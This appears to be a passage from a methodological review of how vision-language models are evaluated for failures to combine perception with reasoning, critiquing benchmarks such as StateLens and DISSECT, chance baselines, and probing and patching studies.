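A hypothetical system reads the facts correctly with probability 0.9 and reasons correctly with probability 0.9. Each call is independent, and combining the two steps adds no errors. Its full-task accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so it gets 19% of questions wrong. The evaluator then runs the perception test and the text-only control on those questions, as new calls. The system passes both with probability 0.81, whatever happened on the full task. The evaluator therefore counts 81% of the system's errors as integration failures, although combining perception and reasoning caused none of them.

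A second system has the same averages, but its results don't depend on chance. It always reads the same 90% of questions correctly and always reasons correctly on the same 90%, and the two groups overlap on 81% of all questions. It fails the full task only when it can't do one of the parts, and it then also fails the separate test for that part, so none of its errors are integration failures.

A third system is like the second but has a real fault. It fails the full task on a fifth of the questions where it can do both parts.

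| System | Full task | Two-call pipeline | Integration share of errors | What repeated runs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on every call | 81% | 81% | 81% | Every question succeeds about 81% of the time |
| Fixed abilities | 81% | 81% | 0% | Each question always succeeds or always fails, and failures match a failed separate test |
| Fixed abilities, faulty combining | 64.8% | 81% | 46% | Some questions always pass both separate tests and always fail the full task |

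The pipeline figures assume that a wrong reading never leads to a right answer. The system with the highest integration share makes no errors in combining perception and reasoning. Its share equals its full-task accuracy, so the share rises as the system improves. The share would be 49% if each part succeeded with probability 0.7, and 90% if that probability were 0.95. Chance alone would therefore produce the growing integration share that Chung and colleagues report.

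Real models probably fall between the first two systems, with some questions they always get right and others they sometimes get wrong. Suppose reading is always correct on 80% of questions and correct half the time on the rest, the same is true of reasoning, and the two kinds of difficulty are independent. The averages are still 90%, 90% and 81%. If *a* and *b* are the chances of reading and reasoning correctly on a given question, the chance of an integration failure is *ab*(1 − *ab*). Averaged over the questions, this is 0.81 − 0.85² = 8.75%, which is 46% of the errors. The system with faulty combining also has a share of 46%, so an evaluator can't tell the two kinds of system apart from the share alone.

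Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) used a baseline of this kind for text in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They chained pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first supplied a number in the second. They took the product of the two separate accuracies as the expected score and counted only a shortfall from it as a reasoning gap. Most models scored below the product. This baseline is less reliable for images, because reading and reasoning concern the same question. If the charts that are hard to read also involve the hardest sums, the two kinds of failure overlap, and a system that combined the two steps without error would score above the product.

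### Separating luck from a fault

An evaluator can measure luck by running each of the three tests many times on the same question with random sampling. If a model reads a chart correctly in 18 of 20 runs and solves the text version in 18 of 20, it should get about 16 of 20 right on the full task if combining the two steps adds no errors. A score of 15 could easily be chance, but a score of 3 would suggest a failure to combine. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate for one question, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the evaluator should average the gap between expected and actual scores over many questions.

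The evaluator should also keep each test's success rate instead of counting the test as passed if any run succeeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) calculates the error that the second method can introduce. Suppose a model solves each of two parts with probability 0.5 and has two tries. Tested separately, it solves each part at least once with probability 0.75, and so both parts with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. When it must solve both parts in the same run, each run succeeds with probability 0.25, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The gap of 12.5 percentage points appears even though combining the parts adds no errors.

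StateLens and most of the MathLens runs use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. (Chung and colleagues sampled from a few models to stop them repeating themselves, and did not control small variations from hardware and software.) Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but not sensitivity to wording, and the three tests use different prompts. A model that narrowly prefers 52 to 50 when asked only for the height of bar B may narrowly prefer 50 when asked for a sum. The null model then still applies, but the wording decides the outcome instead of a random draw. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls fixing the random seed or lowering the temperature brittle, and lists prompt formatting as another source of noise. A thorough evaluator would therefore vary the wording of each test as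 well as sample several answers.

Comparing the two-call pipeline with the full task requires no repeated runs. If combining adds no errors, the two have the same expected accuracy, because chance errors are equally likely in either. The full task should also succeed about as often as the model passes both separate tests, since both have probability *ab*. This table applies these two checks to the 1,077 StateLens chart questions, using counts calculated from Wang and colleagues' published results.

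| Model | Passed both separate tests | Right on full task | Right through pipeline | Integration failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 770 | 684 | 809 | 158 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 944 | 707 | 976 | 268 |
| Molmo | 774 | 625 | 858 | 296 |
| InternVL | 948 | 717 | 977 | 272 |
| MiniCPM | 813 | 663 | 884 | 234 |

All five models do worse on the full task than they would if combining perception and reasoning added no errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls short of that prediction by 86 questions and Qwen3.5-9B by 237. Subtracting the actual score from the predicted one undercounts integration failures, as the earlier comparison of 8.0 points with 14.7 showed, but that helps here because it removes the failures expected by chance. The true shortfall may be larger, since right answers from wrong readings also raise full-task accuracy.

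The pipeline's advantage ranges from 11.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 25.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which is too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest advantage, a difference of 125 questions, is more than seven standard errors from zero, or more than four if the three questions about each chart always succeed or fail together.

The results on CLEVR are mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed both separate tests on 17,916 questions but answered only 12,647 correctly on the full task, a large shortfall. Molmo passed both on 7,014 and answered 10,921 correctly. Its integration failure rate on CLEVR is 57.7%, higher than Qwen's, but these counts don't rule out luck. Many of Molmo's right answers came after a failed extraction, and they could be hiding a real shortfall.

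Wang and colleagues also report that the pipeline correctly answered every chart question classed as an integration failure, from all 158 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to all 296 for Molmo. Under deterministic decoding, this result follows from the definition of an integration failure, so it adds no evidence that combining was the problem. The overall gain is evidence, because it also counts the questions that the model answered correctly without the pipeline but the pipeline gets wrong.

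The null model is also a useful check on other remedies. In the system where luck affects every call, asking the full-task question again would correct 81% of the recorded integration failures. Anyone who reports that a remedy repairs most integration failures should compare it with rephrasing the question and asking again.

*VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, avoids chance variation between calls by measuring perception in the same response as the answer. The model describes the puzzle, reasons and answers, and GPT-5.2 judges the description against a verified one. When the description is correct but the answer is wrong, the error may still be an ordinary reasoning failure, because this design has no text-only control. The paper treats its labels as "diagnostic signals" and not as a causal breakdown.

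### Answering without written steps

The pipeline's gain shows that the model's errors on the full task are not just chance, but it doesn't show that the model fails to combine perception and reasoning. The gain could also come from the extra computation in a second call, which *DISSECT* includes controls for, or from having the model write the values down, which the StateLens full task forbids.

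Under the full-task prompt, the model must answer "directly without reporting intermediate values". For the sum of bars A and B, it has to get from the picture to 89 without writing 37 or 52. In the extraction test, however, the model writes the values itself, and in the text-only control the prompt contains them. So a model that can use a number only after it appears in text would pass both of those tests and fail the full task.

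Qwen3.5-9B wrote brief calculations anyway on the arithmetic and lookup questions in the Mixture set, which created an unplanned experiment. The table gives the number of integration failures out of the jointly solvable questions.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with three chart values | 25 of 26 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 57 |
| Lookup | 33 of 65 | 0 of 118 | 2 of 4 |
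| Ranking | 28 of 35 | 47 of 62 | None solvable |
| Colour sets | 68 of 151 | 25 of 221 | 25 of 44 |

Qwen3.5-9B had no failures on arithmetic and lookup, but it failed 75.8% of the jointly solvable ranking questions (95% confidence interval 63.3% to 85.8%). Picking one of the three groups at random would fail 66.7% of the time, so the model may have been doing no better than guessing. It also failed 28.4% of the jointly solvable questions in the main chart set, which involve only two values and are easier than the three-value arithmetic. The model chose when to write out its steps, and the questions differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing. Still, since the model made no errors combining three values but failed some questions with two, it probably has more trouble with unwritten steps than with combining values.

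If the models have trouble with steps they don't write down, that would also explain why it hardly helped when Wang and colleagues told them to identify the values first without writing them. Evidently, either identifying the values silently was not enough, or the models didn't do it.

In two further checks, Wang and colleagues tried two other wordings of the prompts for all three tests and scored answers leniently, accepting a valid final answer with other text around it. They report the integration failure rate for two models.

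| Model | Original wording, strict scoring | Original wording, lenient scoring | First paraphrase | Second paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 38.2% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 30.2% |
| MiniCPM | 28.8% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 27.6% |

About 4 points of Molmo's original rate came from answers in the wrong format. Lenient scoring also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate on CLEVR slightly, from 54.2% to 52.6%. Accepting extracted pairs in reverse order for sums and differences changed no model's rate by more than 0.6 points. So these results are not due to the choice of a single prompt or to overly strict scoring.

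The paraphrases are weaker evidence against sensitivity to wording than they seem. In the system where chance affects every call, each new wording would give about the same failure rate, but different questions would fail. The number of questions that failed under all three wordings would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues report only the rates.

None of these checks distinguishes a failure to combine from difficulty answering without written steps. Doing so requires letting models write out their reasoning. On the human-written chart questions, which allowed this, the rate was 10.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 12.1% for Molmo, compared with 20.5% and 38.2% on the constructed questions, which didn't. The ban on writing may explain only part of the difference, because the scoring rules also changed. Models also write out their reasoning in MathLens, and some errors still remain in the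 integration category. A ban on writing can't explain those errors, but luck and lenient probes might.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested written reasoning directly on a harder task. The model sees a grid of cards, each with a cost, a weight, a colour, a type and a list of compatible cards. It must choose a set that stays within the budgets and satisfies the other conditions. On grids of eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly for 362 of 400 grids, but chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those. Dai and colleagues call this a multi-evidence integration gap.

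By the definitions used here, much of the leftover error is reasoning failure. Gemma-3-27B, one of the largest models tested, chose a valid set 19.75% of the time from the image and only 33.5% from a complete text version. In a comparison similar to the two-call pipeline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded on 11.75% of the eight-card grids when it answered directly, and on 10.5% when it transcribed the cards first and chose from the transcription. A conventional program succeeded on 96.75% using the same transcriptions, so the model had usually written down what it needed but still couldn't solve the puzzle. On the StateLens charts, by contrast, writing down the values was usually enough.

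Dai and colleagues then let Qwen3-VL-8B work through every card and condition in writing before answering. On 195 eight-card grids, the share of valid choices rose from 5.6% to 48.2%. Because 101 answers were still invalid, they conclude that a sizeable integration gap remains even with written reasoning. But only 53.3% of the final responses contained a readable list of cards. If the scorer counted unreadable responses as invalid, as seems likely from the figures, 91 of the 101 invalid answers were unreadable and the model chose a wrong set only 10 times. In that case, the experiment is good evidence that writing out the steps helps, but it gives little support to the claim that a sizeable gap remains.

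The same experiment shows that letting a model write out its reasoning is not enough if it reaches its output limit before it finishes. A version of the model trained to reason at length hit that limit in every run and produced one valid answer in 195.

Whether needing to write out steps counts as a failure to combine depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who needs short, immediate answers from a chart reader should care that it can't add two bars without writing down their values. Khandelwal and Pavlick likewise measured the gap in text by asking for the answer alone. But the StateLens rates probably overstate how often a model will fail when it can reason in writing. Running the full task with answers only and again with unlimited written reasoning, then comparing the failure rates, would show by how much.

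### What else the residual may contain

Once luck and the ban on writing are out of the way, "failure to combine" still covers several different faults.

One other explanation is that the model chooses the wrong facts. This probably explains few failures on the StateLens charts, where the question names both values. Dai and colleagues used card puzzles to test finding facts separately from deciding which ones are needed. When the prompt described the target cards, four models returned the right ones from eight-card grids 65.75% to 97.5% of the time. When the models had to work out which cards to choose, they succeeded 5.75% to 12.5% of the time. However, deciding which cards to choose is most of the reasoning in that task.

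Adding a second task can also make a model worse at the first. Hosseini and colleagues found that several models missed details, such as the word "each", in a problem they could otherwise solve when a second problem followed it in the prompt. A model may similarly read a chart less carefully when it also has to calculate. That would be a perception error, but no separate perception test could detect it because it would occur only on the full task.

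A model may also read the right values but attach them to the wrong labels, which researchers call a binding error. The three chart operations allow a rough test for the simplest case, in which the model swaps the two values. A swap reverses a comparison but doesn't change the sum, or the difference, since StateLens asks for the absolute difference. If swaps caused most integration failures, comparisons would have by far the highest failure rate. Comparisons do have the highest rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 26.4%, but the rate for sums is still 17.1%. Molmo's rate is lowest for comparisons, at 24.8%, and rises to 43.1% for differences and 45.4% for sums, so swaps can't explain most of its failures. This test doesn't rule out other binding errors, such as using a third bar's value, which could also make a sum wrong.

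Some pictures lead the model to answer from memory. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of familiar things edited to break a well-known rule, such as an animal with an extra leg. In its perception test, the model must draw a box around every instance of what the question asks about, so it can't pass just by remembering the usual number. Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes on 28.6% of these pictures but still gave the wrong count on nearly all of those (26.5% of all the edited pictures). On ordinary questions about whether an object was present, only 2.1% of answers were wrong despite correct boxes.

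The text-only control is very easy here. It includes the count and the fact that someone edited the image, and Qwen3-VL-8B always passed. The control also removes the picture, and the picture seems to trigger the familiar answer. The model gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the edited pictures when it saw them, and for 16.6% when it had only the question.

These failures don't seem to come from a lack of written steps. Ding and colleagues looked at pairs of original and edited pictures for which the model drew different numbers of boxes, and checked whether its answers also differed. The answers differed for 10.9% of pairs when the model answered directly and 13.6% when it reasoned first. The figure rose to 60.9% when the model's own boxes were placed in the prompt before the question, so having the perceived evidence available when it answered helped much more than reasoning first.

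Finally, a model may perceive a fact and lose it over several steps of reasoning. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) measured how accurately Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged claims about an image at different stages of its reasoning. Accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, eventually nearing 50%, the level of random guessing. Writing out steps may therefore remove one source of leftover error and add another. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason before answering questions about objects in photographs, its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 79.7%. Most of the answers that changed from right to wrong concerned objects that had been edited out of the photographs. In one case, the model inferred that a horse was present because it could see a mounted police officer.

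## Can a model's internal activity confirm the diagnosis?

Separate perception tests can't detect a misreading that occurs only on the full task. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such a misreading in the model's internal activity during the failed run. If they can recover the right value from that activity, they usually conclude that the failure came after perception.

### Reading hidden states and swapping them

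A vision-language model splits the question into tokens (words or parts of words) and the image into patches, which it also treats as tokens. Each of its few dozen layers then computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from these hidden states. To build one, a researcher records the states for many charts, fits a weighted sum of them to predict the height of bar B, and tests it on new charts. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show what word the model would produce if it stopped there.

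Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on two charts, one with bar B at 52 and one with bar B at 50, and copies hidden states from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes from 87 to 89, the copied states affect the answer.

The conclusion depends on what the researcher decodes. Finding 37 and 52 in the hidden states suggests that the model read the bars, while finding 89 suggests that it also added them and then lost the result. For "Is there a chair in the image?", the fact and the answer are the same word, so a "yes" in a middle layer could come from seeing a chair or from a bias toward answering yes.

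### Encoded but disconnected

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used the logit lens to sort errors on POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is in a photograph. Zhang took 200 errors from each of three open models and counted the right answer as encoded if it was the top word in at least one of a range of middle layers. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5 had encoded the right answer in 74.5% of its errors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 91.0% and InternVL3 in 68.5%. Each error then gets one of three labels:

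- **Prior override:** the model gave the answer it generally leans towards ("yes" for LLaVA-1.5, "no" for the other two).
- **Encoded but disconnected:** the model answered against its usual leaning, and a middle layer had the right answer.
- **Perception failure:** the model answered against its usual leaning, and no middle layer in the range had the right answer.

| Model | Prior override | Encoded but disconnected | Perception failure |
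|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| InternVL3 | 42% | 8% | 50% |

The prior-override label depends only on the output, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 79% share doesn't show whether the model perceived the object. The other two shares depend heavily on which layers Zhang scanned. In a later experiment that scanned a different range of layers, InternVL3's encoded-but-disconnected errors rose from 16 to 56 out of 200.

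A more serious problem is that the middle layers may favour "yes" whatever the photograph shows. They ranked "yes" first at least 95% of the time when a model wrongly answered "no", but ranked "no" first less than 5% of the time when it wrongly answered "yes". Layers that always favoured "yes" would give almost the same result without containing any information about the image. Checking what these layers favour when the model correctly answers "no" would help settle this.

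A constant push towards "yes" could also explain the results of Zhang's attempted repair. Adding a middle layer's prediction to LLaVA-1.5's final one corrected 85.9% of the encoded-but-disconnected errors, which were all wrong "no" answers. It corrected none of the prior overrides, which were all wrong "yes" answers.

Zhang then used patching to test whether the encoded answer affects the output. For each error, Zhang chose a second question that the model had answered correctly and whose right answer was the opposite. Copying one hidden state from that run into the failing run corrected 0 of 50 errors for LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer does not drive the prediction, and warns that the label doesn't mean the model "knows the answer".

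The warning is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that the information is unused. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model answers "no". The right answer to the second question is then "no", which the model gave. Copying the hidden state from that second run pushes the output toward "no", so the error would remain even if that state completely controlled the output. Zhang chose questions with opposite answers so that copying couldn't fix the error just by transferring the second run's answer. But with only two possible answers, this choice removes the effect the test is meant to find.

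The test also replaced the state of only one token at a time. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The study used photographs of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced hidden states with those from photographs of the same objects in their usual colours. Replacing only the last token's state changed 0 to 1% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing every token's state changed 60 to 84%, and nearly all of that effect came from the image tokens.

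### Information the model has but may not use

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also have better evidence that models encode information they fail to report, because they compared right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. Across ten models, altering a photograph's colour changed the hidden states by similar amounts whether the model named the colour shown or the usual one. Linear probes also read the colour about equally well in both cases. The patching experiment turned right answers into wrong ones, so it shows that the models use the colour information when they answer correctly, but it doesn't explain why they fail to use it otherwise.

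Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used probes to look for the true count in models' internal activity for pictures such as an ostrich with an extra leg. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly gave the familiar count, the probes assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the 7B model.

They then copied the last token's state from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run. In the 3B model, doing this at the start of layer 27 moved the output scores towards the edited count by 0.067, and doing it at the end of that layer moved them by 0.223. The largest shift was 0.301, at the last layer. They infer that the count has little influence until late in the network. But they too replaced only the last token, so the count may have affected the answer earlier through the image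 tokens.

A probe can also find information where the model no longer uses it. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) could still decode some facts from image tokens in late layers, even though swapping those tokens' states there had no consistent effect. The model may already have copied the relevant information to other tokens.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model has worked out the answer. On Dai and colleagues' eight-card puzzles, probes distinguished cards in the valid set from the others with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models rarely chose a valid set, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that the models had solved the puzzles internally. Information about individual cards may not be enough to identify a valid set, and a probe could score somewhat above chance just by favouring cheap, light cards.

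A probe can also recover the right answer from a model's internal activity when the model answers a text-only question wrong. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the right answer among about 50 candidates in 73.9% of a model's errors on a text-only task. So this pattern isn't specific to combining vision with reasoning.

If a probe fails, the information may still be there. A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum can recover, and the model's later layers can compute much more than a weighted sum. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs probes on both the image encoder and the language model to see where information about a chart is lost. It also tests them on combinations of coordinates absent from their training data, so a probe can't succeed by memorising where points usually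 appear. Even so, failure in the language model could mean the information has changed form rather than been lost.

Xu, Tiwari and Zhang report the results that look most like integration failure. Without written reasoning, four recent open models averaged 87 to 91% on separate questions about colour, quantity, position and partly hidden shapes. They averaged only 58.6%, against a chance level of 50%, when asked which side of a scene had more red circles, a question that combines these judgements. Probes could not reliably decode the answer to the combined question before the models began to reason, but it became decodable as the models wrote out their reasoning.

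This is consistent with a model that can make each judgement separately but doesn't yet combine them. However, the researchers tested the separate judgements on other, simpler images, so the models may have misperceived some objects in the combined scenes.

### Looking at the right place

Some researchers use attention as evidence of perception. Attention weights record how much each token draws on every other token, including image tokens. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these weights with image regions that people had marked as containing the evidence. Attention in deeper layers concentrated on the right regions even when the answer was wrong. Attention to the right region doesn't rule out a perception failure, because a model can attend to the top of bar B and still read 50 instead of 52.

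They darken the parts of the image that receive little attention and ask the question again. Across eight models, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3.6 to 11.1 points. Highlighting helps, but perhaps by making the evidence easier to read. For four of the eight models, including the one with the largest gain, the attention map came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. Those gains therefore don't show that the model being helped had already attended to the right part of the image.

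Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, measured how much an answer depends on an object. They replaced the hidden states for that part of the image with an average and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. They did this for 3,500 questions about photographs, divided equally among seven operations, and used the results to describe four kinds of "vision-operation misalignment":

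| Failure | Operations | Evidence in Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Selecting an object | Right answers depend on the object more than wrong ones do |
| Reasoning | Following a relation between objects | Wrong answers depend on the object more |
| Attribute extraction | Verifying, querying, checking existence | Both depend on it strongly |
| Language prior | Choosing, filtering | Both depend on it weakly |

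These labels describe kinds of question, and the differences between right and wrong answers are often too small to diagnose a single error. For relations, the average fall was 1.116 for wrong answers and 0.894 for right ones, a standardised difference of 0.17. If both sets of values are bell-shaped, they overlap by about 93%. The effects for selecting and relating objects also disappeared in LLaVA-1.5.

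The evidence for a language prior is weak too. Replacing the image with plain grey or noise cut the model's accuracy on choosing questions, such as whether a chain is black or yellow, from 89.4% to about 46% (51.1% of the original accuracy). That is no better than picking one of the two options at random.

### Predicting the behavioural label

Vo and colleagues come closest to checking internal activity against behavioural labels on the same questions. They trained a probe for each branch of their tree of outcomes, using the model's hidden states from before it generated an answer.

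The table gives each probe's average precision-recall score across four models, out of 100. Random guessing would score the percentage of positive cases, so the baseline differs for each decision. The last column gives scores for probes trained only on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, then tested on plants and animals.

| Decision | Best probe | Random | Transfer to plants and animals |
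|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model recognise the subject? | 86.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| If not, was the image degraded? | 97.0 | 31.4 | 84.9 |
| If so, did it answer correctly? | 62.7 | 29.6 | 51.9 |
| If it answered wrongly, did naming the subject help? | 53.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

The probe could have reached its highest score by detecting poor image quality, because all the degraded photographs had added blur, noise and compression and the others did not. The transfer scores are hard to judge without random baselines, which would differ for the new questions. If those baselines were similar to the original ones, the scores for recognition and the last decision would be close to chance.

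The probes barely distinguished errors that are corrected by naming the subject from errors that persist after the model is given the name. This distinction matters most here because the corrected errors are the closest to integration failures. The two kinds of error may look alike inside the model, the probes may have been too weak, or the behavioural labels may have been noisy.

Vo and colleagues also used the predicted labels to choose a form of help for each question, which raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. But in most settings the largest part of the gain came from questions where GPT-5 supplied relevant facts, which could help even if the diagnosis were wrong.

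Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the errors that behavioural tests class as integration failures are also the ones where the needed facts can be decoded from the model's internal activity. Ding and colleagues assign their "seen but not used" label from behaviour alone. Dai and colleagues ran behavioural tests and probes on the same kind of puzzle, but they report the probe results by puzzle size, not by whether the model had read every card correctly.

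The StateLens charts would suit such a test because the two values needed for each question are known and the models' weights are public. A researcher could train probes on other charts to read both values, then apply them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states during the full task. If the behavioural labels are right, the values should be about as easy to decode in the 158 integration failures as in the 612 questions where the model passed all three tests, and harder to decode in the 144 extraction failures. If the values were much harder to decode in the integration failures than in the questions the model passed, many of those failures might be misreadings that occur only when the model also has to calculate.

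## What can be done when there is no symbolic ground truth?

Most photographs and textbook illustrations come with no record of the facts they show. Evaluators have used three substitutes, each of which requires a different assumption.

| Substitute | Where the facts come from | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The model under test describes the image | The description includes what the question needs, and the model hasn't already worked out the answer in it |
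| Human annotation | People write the facts down, often by correcting a machine's draft | The annotators listed every needed fact and added no reasoning |
| Judging the written reasoning | There is no list of facts, and a person or another model looks for the mistake | The written steps show where the model went wrong, and the judge can recognise the type of mistake |

### Letting the model describe the image

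The two-call pipeline needs no list of facts, since the model writes its own. A similar early framework, Prism (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024), uses one model to describe the image and another to reason over the description. An evaluator who keeps the second model fixed can compare how well different models describe images. But a right answer through Prism doesn't show that the first model can perceive and reason separately but fails to combine the two, because the second model may be better at reasoning.

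In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) had the same model caption images and answer questions from the captions. The images show computer-rendered everyday objects, such as chairs, in one of four positions. The questions ask what an object is or where it is, sometimes across several images. In a separate conversation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned each image with the category and location of its objects, and these captions then replaced the images. Because software generated the scenes, Weng and colleagues could also supply true captions, and comparing results from the two kinds of caption shows what the model's own captions miss.

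| Questions | Images | Own captions | Images and own captions | True captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of an object | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Location of an object | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| An object picked out by its location | 57.5% | 75.6% | 55.8% | 66.0% |
| Hardest combined questions about location | 29.3% | 46.7% | 36.5% | 61.3% |

On simple location questions, the model's own captions raised accuracy by 28.7 points. The prompts suggested step-by-step reasoning, so a ban on written steps can't explain this gain, though it might explain the one in StateLens. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is integrating visual information into the reasoning.

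They also describe the results from the model's own captions and from true captions as comparable, but true captions added another 26.3 points on the simple location questions. Many of the model's captions must therefore have been wrong or incomplete. An evaluator working with ordinary photographs would have no true captions and could easily miss this remaining perception problem.

Performance with true captions is not a reliable upper bound either. When the question picked out an object by its location, the model did better with its own captions than with the true ones. More accurate facts shouldn't hurt, so the form of the captions probably matters too.

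### DISSECT's five versions of each question

*DISSECT* (April 2026) also relies on self-description. Kukreja and colleagues chose chemistry and biology because they believe text alone can't adequately describe molecular structures or anatomical drawings. They present each question in five ways. The last column gives the chemistry scores of InternVL3-78B, a large open model.

| Version | What the model receives | Accuracy |
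|---|---|---|
| Vision+Text (V+T), the full task | The image and the question | 62.4% |
| Text-Only (T), the blind baseline | The question | 21.1% |
| Vision-Only (V) | One image with the question printed on it | 53.4% |
| Human Oracle (O_H) | The image, the question and an expert's annotation | 74.6% |
| Model Oracle (O_M), the two-call pipeline | The question and the model's own description | 68.9% |

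They calculate five measures from these accuracies:

| Measure | Formula | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|
| Language prior gap | T ÷ (V+T) | 0.34 |
| Extraction gap | (V+T) − V | 9.0 points |
| Perception gap | O_H − (V+T) | 12.2 points |
| Integration gap | O_M − (V+T) | 6.5 points |
| Perception fidelity | O_H − O_M | 5.7 points |

The names "extraction gap" and "perception fidelity" are misleading. The extraction gap measures how much worse a model does when it has to read the question from the picture, and is unrelated to the extraction test for facts. A higher perception fidelity means the model's description was less useful than the expert's.

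### Extra computation or a failure to combine?

The pipeline gives the model a second call and lets it write a long description, while the full-task prompt asks for only the answer. Kukreja and colleagues used three controls to test whether these advantages explain the integration gap. In the first, the model reasoned step by step with the image in view. In the second, it used its built-in thinking mode, if it had one. In the third, it described the image, then answered in a second call that included both the description and the image. The table gives some of the chemistry results.

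| Model | Full task | Own description | Step by step | Thinking mode | Two passes with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 62.4% | 68.9% | 64.7% | None | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.5% | 57.2% | 51.3% | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 28.4% | 38.9% | 29.4% | None | 28.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 72.0% | 74.6% | 76.1% | 72.4% |

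The "residual integration gap" is the pipeline's accuracy minus the step-by-step accuracy. For InternVL3-78B this is 68.9 − 64.7 = 4.2 points, so step-by-step reasoning recovered 2.3 points of the original 6.5-point gap.

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting and thinking modes explain at most a quarter of the gap in open models, but in their own results, step-by-step reasoning recovered 35% of the gap for InternVL3-78B and the thinking mode recovered 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It is unclear what produced the 63% figure, because the paper refers to the thinking modes of QwQ and Qwen3-VL, which are different models from Qwen2.5-VL. Still, some of the gap remained for every open model they tested this way.

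The most informative control gives the model both its description and the image in the second call. InternVL3-78B scored 63.6% in this control, compared with 68.9% when it had the same description without the image. So most of the gain depends on removing the image, not just on making a second call. Weng and colleagues similarly found that restoring the images beside the captions cut accuracy on simple location questions from 73.0% to 54.5%.

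This looks more like interference from the image than an inability to combine perception with reasoning. With the description in the prompt, the model could have ignored the image and answered as it did in the pipeline. Kukreja and colleagues attribute the failure to the layers that connect the vision and language parts of the network. But the model used the same layers to write the description, so the result doesn't isolate them as the cause.

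### How much weight the numbers can bear

The results for the three closed models are suspiciously uniform. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all have a chemistry integration gap of exactly +0.8 points and a residual gap of exactly −2.6 after the step-by-step control. If 5% of a model's answers changed between the full task and the pipeline, the standard error of its gap on 7,000 questions would be about 0.27 points. Even if the three models had the same true gap, they would then all show the same figure to a tenth of a point only about one time in 80, and these models matched on two gaps.

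The paper's text also disagrees with its results table. The text says that the study covered 18 models, but the table lists 17. The text gives an average chemistry integration gap of 7.8 points for open models, but the 14 open models in the table average 8.1. The text also reports average perception-fidelity gaps in chemistry of 6.8 points for open models and 5.4 for closed ones, and concludes that closed models describe images better. In the table, the closed models have the larger gaps, at 6.9 to 7.1 points, while no open model's gap exceeds 5.9.

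These may be slips in preparing the paper, but they make its finer comparisons unreliable, including the contrast between open and closed models. The finding that open models often do better when working from their own descriptions is more reliable, because Weng and colleagues found it with rendered objects and Wang and colleagues with charts.

### What a free description can hide

A model's description of an image can contain the answer. One of *DISSECT*'s examples asks the model to identify the functional group circled in a chemical structure. In the first call, the model sees this question and is told to identify all functional groups but not to answer. The sample description says that the circle highlights a hydroxyl group, so in the second call the model only has to repeat this answer. If the model had got the full task wrong, the evaluator would record an integration failure on a question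 that needed almost no reasoning. Kukreja and colleagues don't report checking whether models followed the instruction not to answer.

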